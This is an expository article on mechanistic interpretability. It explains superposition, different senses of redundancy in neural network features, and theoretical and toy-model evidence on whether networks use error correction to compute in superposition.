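# Why neural networks represent features redundantly, and why some directions in their activations are more sensitive than others

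## Features, directions and the meanings of redundancy

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the network's parameters automatically, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in those lists stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

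Neural networks seem to hold information redundantly, though people mean several different things by that. Networks also react more strongly to some small changes in their activations than to others of the same size. One proposal is that both result from a need to correct errors.

### Activation vectors, features and readouts

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer for one position in the input. When GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, processes "He ran home", its activation vector for "home" has 768 numbers at every layer. GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. If the stream holds (2, 0) and the next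 layer outputs (1, 3), the stream then holds (3, 3).

Space in the residual stream is scarce. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain another hundred.

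A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. To get a candidate direction for gender, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a model on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted one activation vector from the other, and averaged the differences over at least thirty pairs. When several features are active at once, the activation vector is a weighted sum:

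a = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

Here each x is the strength of a feature and each f is the unit vector for its direction.

Later layers recover a feature through a readout, the dot product of the activation vector with a direction those layers use. The vector (3, 4) has a readout of 3 along (1, 0) and a readout of 5 along (0.6, 0.8). The direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction for writing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy", two features whose directions overlap. A readout direction for "cat" that is orthogonal to the "happy" direction still recovers "cat" perfectly, and "happy" can be recovered in the same way. Once features outnumber dimensions, not every feature can have such a readout direction.

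Researchers don't know the true directions and most often guess them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The vector for "home" might come out as 4 times a direction for dwellings plus 2 times a direction for male subjects, with thousands of other entries at zero. However, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simple linear methods. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has also argued that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. A dot product can recover a property from a vector even if that property is not one of the vector's building blocks.

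Researchers intervene on a direction to find out whether a network uses it. A perturbation adds a small vector to an activation vector and lets the remaining layers run as usual. For example, researchers might shift the vector for "ran" slightly along the gender direction while the model processes "She ran home". An ablation removes a direction or a component by setting its value to zero or to its average. Ablating the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (0, 4) if it is set to zero, or (1, 4) if it is set to an average of 1.

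Both interventions require a measure of how much the output changed. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. Suppose a model gives "home" a probability of 0.5. If an intervention cuts that to 0.25 and the other tokens gain in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.14. A cut to 0.10 gives about 0.51. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a value of 0.5 to mark the point where a perturbation had clearly changed the output.

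### Three features in a plane

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by means of directions that are not quite orthogonal. The smallest case worth working through has three features in two dimensions, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is (1, 0), and the readouts along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two values of −1/2 are interference, the false signal that one active feature produces in the readout of another because their directions overlap. The ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, removes this interference because it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The readouts are then 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

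When the first two features are on together, the activation vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The threshold leaves the correct two features, but at half their proper strength. When all three are on, the vectors cancel and every readout is zero. The scheme works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually off and few are on together.

### The same thing in hundreds of dimensions

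In a large space the overlaps can be much smaller. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives the same scaling for its synthetic feature directions. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the typical size is about 0.036.

No arrangement can make the largest overlap between two vectors much smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites the bound that among n unit vectors in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n−m)/(m(n−1))), which approaches 1/√m when n is much larger than m. For three vectors in a plane the bound is 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is optimal. If a network can tolerate a small fixed overlap, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026)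 explains this, but adds that overlap between related features can be meaningful rather than noise.

Small overlaps between feature directions add up. If k features are active at equal strength and their directions are random, the interference in the readout of any other feature has a typical size of √(k/d). Heimersheim and Mendel use a figure of roughly 100 active features out of about 20,000. In d = 768 dimensions, that gives interference of 0.36, compared with a readout of 1 for a feature that is active. Sparse activity matters because if all 20,000 features were active, the interference would be about 5, and no single feature could be read out.

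Even with interference of 0.36, a cut-off at 0.5 would, on these simple assumptions, count about one inactive feature in twelve as active, which is over 1,600 false positives. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference would fall to 0.16 and the same cut-off would wrongly count fewer than one in a thousand. GPT-2 does not have random directions or equal strengths, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they do show that storing features this way leaves a network with errors to deal with.

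### The toy models of 2022

The calculations above show that superposition is possible, but not that training will find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find it. They generated artificial inputs x with n features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the input into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tried to reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features they had marked as more important. The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, so it is easy to see what the network has learned.

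Without the ReLU, the network represented the m most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were dense. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to represent more of them than it had dimensions. At first it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In other settings the directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. Because this overlap is positive, a threshold at zero lets it through. The networks learned a slightly negative bias b, which in effect raises the threshold, and longer feature vectors to make up for the lost signal.

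The paper also defines the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets as the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto its direction. In the three-vector example, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three features together use both available dimensions.

Two further experiments in the paper bear on sensitivity. In the first, the network had to output the absolute value of every feature through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features, and it succeeded at least in limited cases. This is called computation in superposition, meaning that the network calculates new features in the crowded space as well as storing them. In the second, the researchers looked for the small input changes that did the most damage, and found that vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. An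 attacker can change many overlapping features slightly at once, and the interference adds up in the readout of the target. Superposition on its own therefore makes a network easier to disturb, so if large networks turn out to withstand small perturbations, something else must explain it.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks, and four years later the question is only partly settled. Researchers still use toy models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses them to study how superposition clutters a network's weights. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in a similar model and found that under strong superposition the error falls in proportion to 1/m, as the squared overlaps do. They report strong superposition in four families of open language models. This is fairly easy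 to argue for tokens, because more than fifty thousand of them are known to share a few thousand dimensions at most.

The number of more abstract features is unknown. *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes near-orthogonal features as an observed property of trained models, but its argument assumes that features far outnumber dimensions, which is still in doubt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are more cautious, which seems right. They say that the evidence for superposition in large language models is only indirect, mainly that SAEs succeed in finding interpretable directions. Barez and colleagues also class superposition as one of the field's hypotheses.

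### Four things called redundancy

Superposition is a form of compression, so discussing it alongside redundancy, as people often do, is confusing. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a code in which four neurons represent every combination of colour and shape in a small set, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Flipping one of the four bits gives a different number, with no spare copy to check it against. Similarly, deleting the second coordinate of the three vectors in the plane turns both f₂ and f₃ into (−1/2, 0), so no readout can distinguish them.

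A spread code, by contrast, distributes one feature over many neurons, so no single neuron carries its value cleanly and a readout has to pool them. In a layer of two neurons, features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are both spread, but they are not in superposition because there are no more features than dimensions. Ablating either direction removes its feature completely. The idea of a spread code makes most sense where each coordinate is a neuron with its own activation function. It makes less sense in the residual stream because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out, rotating all the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged.

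A network may also hold several readable copies of the same information. Suppose one neuron is active when the text is French, and a second neuron always has the same value as the first. A readout can use either one. But if the next layer uses only the first neuron, ablating that neuron ruins the behaviour even though the second still carries the information. Being able to read out a property is also weak evidence that the network has a feature for it. Olah imagines a network with a separate neuron for each coloured shape. A simple linear classifier could easily detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, though the network has no feature for red.

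Finally, a network can have backup components, which take over when another component is removed. A backup that is inactive until then adds nothing to the intact network's residual stream, so a network can have a backup without a second readable copy.

Superposition can also occur without any of the other three. When two features point in opposite directions along a single coordinate, neither is spread out, copied or backed up. Some of the four can also occur together. In an example from Olah, neurons A and B together mean "green", D and E together mean "square", and each neuron responds to a few different features, so the code is both spread out and superposed. Evidence for one of the four is therefore not evidence for the rest, and showing that a network uses superposition does not show that it has spare copies.

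### Two questions and their candidate answers

There are four possible explanations for why networks have any of these kinds of redundancy. The first is that spreading or copying a feature protects it by letting later layers clean up the interference in its readout. The second is that spread codes are a side effect of packing many features into few neurons and protect nothing. The third is that properties of text occur together so often in the training data that the same information can be read from several directions, even though the network hasn't built any copies. The fourth is that redundant solutions take up more of the space of possible parameters, so training tends to find them whether or not they help.

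According to the error-correction account, the cause of redundancy also makes feature directions sensitive. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress small deviations scattered over thousands of readouts while letting real signals through, so a push along one feature direction should get past the correction at a size where a random push does not.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two alternative explanations for the robustness they measured. Training may have made networks stable around familiar activation vectors for reasons unrelated to error correction. Or real activation vectors may lie on a curved surface within the larger space, with later layers moving stray vectors back onto it, which would not require a fixed set of feature directions. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report raised the simpler possibility that any network that behaves correctly and represents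 features linearly would give similar results, with or without superposition.

The comparison may also use an unsuitable baseline. In GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space were much less sensitive than random directions with the same average and correlations as real activation vectors. Almost any direction could therefore look special when compared with the evenly drawn ones.

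## Redundancy as protection against interference

The toy models of 2022 mostly stored features and read them out once. A language model passes features through dozens of layers, and each layer computes new features from imperfect readouts of the old ones. A small readout error can therefore become a false feature in the next layer, and nothing marks it as false for later layers.

According to the error-correction account, a threshold can remove interference at each step only while the interference in a readout is clearly smaller than a real signal. Spreading each feature over many neurons keeps the interference that small in almost every readout. If this account is right, networks spread features this way because they could not compute in superposition otherwise.

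### One neuron per feature, or thirty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features, five of which are active at a time. If each feature uses a single random neuron, each neuron serves about ten features. The five active features turn on five neurons, and about 50 inactive features use those same neurons, so they look active too.

Now suppose each feature uses 30 random neurons and adds 1 to each of them when it is active. The readout is the average over those 30 neurons, and the feature counts as active if the readout is at least 1/2. An active feature always meets this threshold because it contributes 1 to its own readout. An inactive feature shares an average of 30 × 30/1,000 = 0.9 neurons with each active feature, so the five active features together produce an average of 4.5 overlaps and a readout of 0.15. The chance that an inactive feature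 has at least 15 overlaps, enough to be counted by mistake, is about 1 in 28,000, so the expected number of false features is about 0.4.

| Neurons per feature | Average interference | Inactive features that pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | about 50 |
| 30 | 0.15 | about 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.30 | about 35 |
| 200 | 1.00 | nearly all |

Spreading a feature over more neurons changes how the errors are distributed but does not reduce the noise. The average interference rises with every extra neuron, and its typical fluctuation is about 0.07 whether each feature uses one neuron or thirty. That is the same √(k/d) as for random directions, with k = 5 and d = 1,000. With one neuron per feature, a readout is exactly right 199 times out of 200 and completely wrong the other time. With thirty, nearly every readout is slightly wrong but almost none are badly wrong, and a threshold can remove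 the slight errors.

With 200 neurons per feature, the codes overlap so much that the average interference equals the signal, and the code fails. A higher threshold would fix this if exactly five features were always active. But if the number of active features varied between three and ten, some inactive features would have higher readouts than some active ones, and no fixed threshold would work.

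This kind of code also tolerates damage. Ablating one of a feature's 30 neurons lowers its readout from 1 to 0.97, which is still far above the threshold. But the layer has no spare neurons, since each one serves about 300 features.

The example doesn't account for the layer's size. Applying a threshold to 10,000 readouts takes 10,000 neurons, but the layer has only 1,000. A network in superposition therefore has to remove interference from its features without giving each one its own neuron.

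### Computing every AND at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could do this. They began with a single layer and a task called the universal AND, in which the input has m on-or-off features and the network has to compute, for every pair, whether both are on. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024), an earlier write-up of the project, gives the example of a vision model that detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". A network can also use ANDs to build other logical functions. For instance, "x or y but not both" equals x + y − 2·(x AND y).

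The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair of features. The neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Suppose a neuron is connected to wheels, windows, fur and water. It outputs 0 if only one of them is on and 1 if two are on, but the output is the same whichever two they are. To find out whether wheels and windows are both on, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both are on, all of these neurons output at least 1. If only wheels is on, a neuron fires only if it is also connected to another active feature, and most are not.

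The construction works because such coincidences become rare as the layer grows. In a layer of d neurons, each feature connects to each neuron with probability log²m/√d. A given pair of features then shares about log⁴m neurons, regardless of d. The number of those neurons that also connect to a given third feature is about log⁶m/√d, which shrinks towards zero as d grows. If at most s features are on, the readout error is at most about s²·log²m/√d.

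Success requires every readout to be within a small distance ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every permitted input. If some cut-off only had to separate the "on" cases from the "off" cases, the two groups could lie arbitrarily close together. Hänni and colleagues show that the next layer may then be unable to compute an AND of two such features, however wide the layer is.

The number of neurons this takes depends on how the input is encoded. If every input feature has its own coordinate, the width only needs to grow as a power of log m. If the input is itself in superposition, the paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, though one of its theorems gives √m. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100.

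However, the ignored logarithms are large. Even in the easier case, the proof requires a width proportional to log⁸m. For 1,000 features, log⁸m is about five million, ten times the number of neurons the obvious solution needs. The powers in the proof are generous, so a real network might need far fewer neurons, but the theorem gives no guarantee at that size. Vaintrob and colleagues expected any version of this in real models to differ in important ways, because it would have to keep errors low at finite width.

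### Errors from one layer to the next

Vaintrob and colleagues also warned that errors would probably become unmanageable if many such layers were stacked. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates how fast errors grow in a related construction, in which one large network runs many small circuits. Without correction, each layer multiplies the error by about √(Td/D), where Td is the total number of neurons in the small circuits and D is the number in the large network. If the circuits have ten times as many neurons as the network, the factor is about 3.2, and an error of 0.001 reaches 1, the size of the signal, after six layers.

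Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting an error-correction layer after every layer of ANDs. It takes in a noisy encoding of the features and puts out a cleaner encoding of the same features. It works as follows:

1. It reads every feature through the old readout directions, errors included.
2. It writes every feature onto a fresh random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random plus or minus sign on each.
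3. It rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase-shaped function built out of ReLUs.

The first two steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both, and the network never needs a separate neuron for each feature. Rounding then happens at the network's existing neurons. A neuron assigned to one active feature should receive 1 or −1, and a neuron with no active features should receive 0. If errors turn 1 and 0 into 0.9 and 0.2, rounding restores them. Rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3 at a neuron. The new encoding has its own interference of about √(s/d), which doesn't depend on the noise in the old encoding as long as that noise stayed below the limit.

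Correction can fail in two ways. Three or more active features can land on the same neuron with the same sign and push its input past the end of the staircase, though this is rare if few features are active. Small errors can also add up, because each neuron collects errors from all of the roughly m/√(sd) features assigned to it. The signs are random, so the errors partly cancel, and the total is about ε·√(m/√(sd)). If s is fixed and the incoming error ε is about 1/√d, the total is about √m/d^(3/4), which stays below 1/3 only if m is smaller than about d^1.5.

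The paper's main result is that a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithms, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width, and the network uses 2L layers to emulate a circuit with L layers. A network 10,000 neurons wide could in principle emulate a circuit a million gates wide.

Alternating computation with repair is an old idea. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann used it to design a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. After each computing step, a restoring step took a bundle with, say, 90 percent of its wires on and brought it closer to 100 percent. This required a great many extra parts. In superposition, the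 errors come from other features on the same neurons rather than from faulty parts, so adding redundancy to one feature adds interference to others. This is why the table above has a best value in the middle.

The theorem requires strong sparsity, with at most s features active in the input and at every intermediate step of the circuit. The required width grows with s², so ten times as many active features need a hundred times as many neurons. The proofs also assume that s is below about d^(1/3), which is roughly 15 for a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Mendel's rough figure of 100 active features is well above that. Even when the circuit is sparse enough, the guarantee excludes a negligible fraction of inputs.

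The features must also be either on or off, because rounding works only when the correct value is known to be a whole number. If a feature can have any strength between 0 and 1, a network can still remove noise from it when it is off, but it cannot tell a true strength of 0.7 from a true strength of 0.6 with an error of 0.1. Hänni and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

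### Parameters set the limit

The exponent of 1.5 comes from one particular construction, and another might do better. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) found how much better by calculating how much information the parameters must hold in networks that compute a chosen list of ANDs instead of all of them.

A network design that can compute any list of ANDs, depending only on its parameters, needs different parameters for different lists. A list of 10,000 ANDs can be put in 10,000! different orders, so specifying an order takes about 118,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is nearly 15,000 weights. A network with a single square weight matrix therefore needs one that connects at least 122 neurons to 122 others, whatever its activation function or wiring.

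In general, computing m′ features takes on the order of m′·log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, this requires at least about √(m′·log m′) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. This bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half, but it is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter.

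The universal AND is consistent with this limit, even though it produces about m²/2 outputs from far fewer than m neurons. The limit applies to almost all the functions in a large class, but not necessarily to any particular one. The universal AND is always the same function, so its parameters don't need to record a choice of list.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′·log m′ neurons. It uses much the same code as the 30-neuron example. Each feature gets a random set of neurons, its readout is the average over that set, and a cut-off at 1/2 recovers the original features exactly. To compute an AND, the network sends both inputs to the same set of neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A further spreading and averaging step then reduces the noise.

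However, the basic version allows only two active inputs at a time. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v·2^v·log m. The factor v·2^v is 160 for v = 5 but about 10³² for v = 100, so this construction is not a realistic model of a network with a hundred active features. Hänni and colleagues' construction is less economical with neurons, but the number it needs grows much more slowly with the number of active features.

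Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, went beyond ANDs to arbitrary small networks. They concluded that fitting T small networks, each with n parameters, into one large network takes about k·T·n parameters, ignoring logarithms, if only k of the small networks are active at once. The large network's parameter count therefore limits how many small networks it can hold. Its neuron count would be the limit if each small network had its own neurons.

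If each small neuron were assigned to only one large neuron, two active small networks that shared a large neuron would give it conflicting inputs and it would misfire. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore represent each small neuron with about log M large ones, where M is the number of neurons in a layer, and take the average, so that a few misfires barely change the result. With M = 10,000, each small neuron is represented by about nine large ones.

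The original calculation was partly wrong, according to an August 2025 note at the top of the post, which points to a corrected version. The construction controlled the noise in one layer but let it grow too much over several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this by assigning neurons differently. It puts the maximum number of circuits at about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the width of the large network, d is the width of each circuit and z is the number of circuits active at once. This is still proportional to the number of parameters, since a layer of width D has D² weights.

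The first version ran into difficulty because a circuit's weights remain in place when the circuit is inactive. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones. The inactive circuits process that signal as if it were real input, and some of the result leaks back into the active circuits one layer later. Because there are thousands of inactive circuits, this feedback soon becomes the largest source of error.

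The remedy is to make each circuit ignore small inputs when it should be off. Its ReLUs then output zero, and noise can get through only at neurons that an active circuit uses. The error grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. With D = 10,000, d = 10, z = 5 and 2,000 circuits, the formula gives an error of about 0.1 in the second layer and 0.3 in the tenth, leaving out constant factors.

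At width 10,000, superposition has a modest advantage over dedicated neurons, which could hold 1,000 such circuits. The formula D²/(z²d²) gives 40,000 circuits with superposition, but it omits a logarithm that brings the number below 5,000. Keeping the error well below the signal would reduce the number further.

*Rotations in superposition* describes a network with hand-set weights that rotates many two-dimensional inputs in superposition. According to a comment on the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Here T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit, and D is the width of the network. If the circuits together have ten times as many neurons as the network, the network must be at least about 2,500 times as wide as each circuit. For circuits of four neurons, that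 means about 10,000 neurons in every layer.

### Is spreading necessary?

All of these constructions spread features over several neurons and remove noise as they compute. The case that any network computing in superposition must remove noise is much stronger than the case that it must spread features.

If errors grow by a constant factor in every layer, a deep network has to suppress them somehow, whatever code it uses. The growth rate comes from a particular construction, though, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* leaves open whether other parts of a transformer, such as layer normalisation and the softmax, could help to reduce noise. Still, it is hard to see how a network could run thousands of overlapping circuits through dozens of layers with no suppression.

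*Circuits in Superposition 2* copies each circuit neuron onto S network neurons, and no two circuits share more than one network neuron. The average squared error from overlaps is the same for every value of S, just as the fluctuation of 0.07 in the example didn't change between one neuron and thirty. Spreading over more neurons limits only the worst case, since a single active circuit can shift another's readout by at most 1/S of its signal.

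A defender of the account could reply that in a large network the worst case happens all the time. In the example, a given feature had only a 1 in 200 chance of being completely misread, but with 10,000 features that meant an average of 50 misreadings per input. I think this settles the question for codes that assign neurons at random and must handle any combination of active features. It doesn't settle it for networks in general, because training can adapt a code to the combinations that occur, and features that are never active together don't need the same protection from each other.

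Computing in superposition does not always require error correction, because some constructions have no noise to correct. *Compressed computation under l loss* mentions a hand-designed network by Gibson (2025) that computes in superposition with zero error, but only if exactly one circuit is active at a time. A language model is unlikely to meet that condition. A comment on *Ping pong computation in superposition* also describes its construction as noiseless and based on a quite different principle from earlier ones.

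The lower bounds on the number of parameters a network needs also don't show whether a feature should use one neuron or thirty. Adler and Shavit derive them by counting the bits needed to specify a function, and that argument applies even to machines that are not neural networks.

The constructions that do spread features use different numbers of neurons per feature. Adler and Shavit's code uses a number proportional to log m, Bushnaq and Mendel's uses about log M, and the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues uses √(d/s). In a layer of 10,000 neurons with one active feature, the correction layer would use 100 neurons per feature, and Bushnaq and Mendel's construction would use about nine. The theory therefore doesn't predict a particular number, so finding that a trained network spreads its features over some number of neurons would not confirm it.

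*Circuits in Superposition 2* suggests an upper limit on redundancy. It argues that each circuit can use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. Most neurons could still be active at once, because two ReLUs together can form a function such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1. Such a pair can suppress noise even when both neurons are on. In GPT-2, about 20 percent of neurons are active at any moment, far more than the paper's construction would suggest.

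Spread codes also appear where they protect nothing, which is a more serious problem for the account. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of input features, up to a small error. Every feature affects every neuron in that layer, and each AND is spread over all the neurons. The layer has not been trained, so training cannot have produced the spreading because it helped the network. A spread code in a trained network might therefore be left over from its random starting point.

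The random layer also confirms that a linear readout is weak evidence of a feature, since its ANDs can be read out linearly but nothing uses them. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, instead infer the redundancy of a network's code from how its activations vary together. This can show that the code is redundant but not why, since correlations in the training data could also make activations vary together.

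Directly observing the correction would be better evidence. A layer that rounds should erase small disturbances and let larger ones through. Hänni and colleagues consider the plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence of this, but they say that their way of looking at neural networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Bushnaq and Mendel say that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the way their construction needs.

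Experiments on small trained networks offer a more direct test, and their results so far are mixed. *Compressed computation under l loss* reports a network that learned sparse codes much like those of Hänni and colleagues, while *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a toy model of the universal AND. The design of such experiments matters a great deal. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors first appear in the second layer, when noise from inactive circuits leaks back into active ones. These errors don't arise in a network with only one computing layer, so training puts little pressure on it to correct them unless the researchers add noise to its inputs.

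## Whether small trained networks learn redundant codes

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them. Researchers have therefore trained networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, on tasks with more features than neurons. Only some of these networks learn to spread each feature over several neurons. The best-known early example probably did not compute in superposition.

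### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the compressed-computation model in 2025 as a test case for methods that split a network's parameters into separate mechanisms. It has 100 input features and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x straight to the output, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x).

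With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so an ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. The average over all 100 features is 0.0833. The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06. It also responded to all 100 features in much the same way, using a combination of neurons for each, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

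*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced this advantage to the residual connection. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and read the outputs along the same directions. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03. If features 3 and 7 overlap by 0.03 and feature 7 has the value 1, the residual connection adds 0.03 to output 3, and the neurons have to subtract it. The neurons were therefore effectively trained to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M contains all these overlaps with their signs reversed.

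The extra term made a low loss easier to reach. When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices with increasingly large entries, the loss fell steadily until the entries were around 0.03, then rose again. To test whether the noise only helped training find a solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with the mixing matrix and continued training it on clean labels. The loss went straight back to the level of the obvious strategy.

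The loss can only go so low because the neurons' contribution to the output is a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional part of the 100-dimensional output space. On clean labels, the 100 targets are almost uncorrelated and equally variable, so any 50 dimensions miss about half of their total squared size. The lowest possible loss is then 0.0833 − p/32, where p is the probability that a feature is active. At p = 0.02, no choice of weights can bring the loss even 1 percent below that of the obvious strategy. A mixing matrix makes the target more variable in some directions than in others, so 50 well-chosen dimensions can cover more than half of its total squared size. For a matrix like the one in the original model, the lowest possible loss drops to about 0.057, close to what the trained network achieved.

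The weights fit this explanation, because the directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly within the 50 dimensions that M favours. Bhagat and colleagues also built an untrained network by factorising M, and it beat the obvious strategy too, but by less than the trained network did. They did not fully work out the trained solution, which is why their title includes "probably". Even so, neither the low loss nor the even treatment of all 100 features is evidence of computation in superposition.

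The toy models of 2022 also minimised squared error, and they found superposition. Their ReLU came after the readout, where it could remove interference, whereas the compressed-computation model ends with the readout, so any interference goes straight into the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses the smallest case, two on-or-off features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. A linear readout can explain at most half of their variance however sparse they are, which is no better than keeping one feature and dropping the other. With a ReLU after the readout, errors occur only when both features are on. If each feature is on with probability p, the total error falls from p to 2p², or from 0.01 to 0.0002 when p = 0.01.

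### Raising the error to the fourth power

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 100 features and 50 neurons but removed the residual connection, so the labels were clean. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. Under squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest, as expected.

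They then trained it on the average fourth power of the error, following a suggestion by Lucius Bushnaq. One output wrong by 1 and a hundred outputs wrong by 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01, so the fourth-power loss penalizes the single large error a hundred times more than the small errors combined. Trained this way, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious strategy, and 26 times lower than that of an improved version that adds a constant to the outputs of the ignored features. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

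The limit on squared error also applies to this network, so its average squared error can't be noticeably lower than that of a network that ignores half the features. A network using the obvious strategy gets an output exactly right 199 times out of 200 and misses an active feature completely the other time, while the network trained on fourth powers is slightly wrong almost everywhere. This is the same tradeoff as between using one neuron per feature and using thirty, and training led to small, widespread errors as soon as the loss penalized large errors more heavily.

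In the trained network, each feature has a large positive weight, about 0.34, to each of five to seven neurons, and a small negative weight, about −0.02, to all the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature's input is positive, the large weights turn on the neurons in its codeword, and the small negative weights keep the others at zero.

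To confirm that codewords identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values produced by one feature and moved them onto the codeword neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was always the largest.

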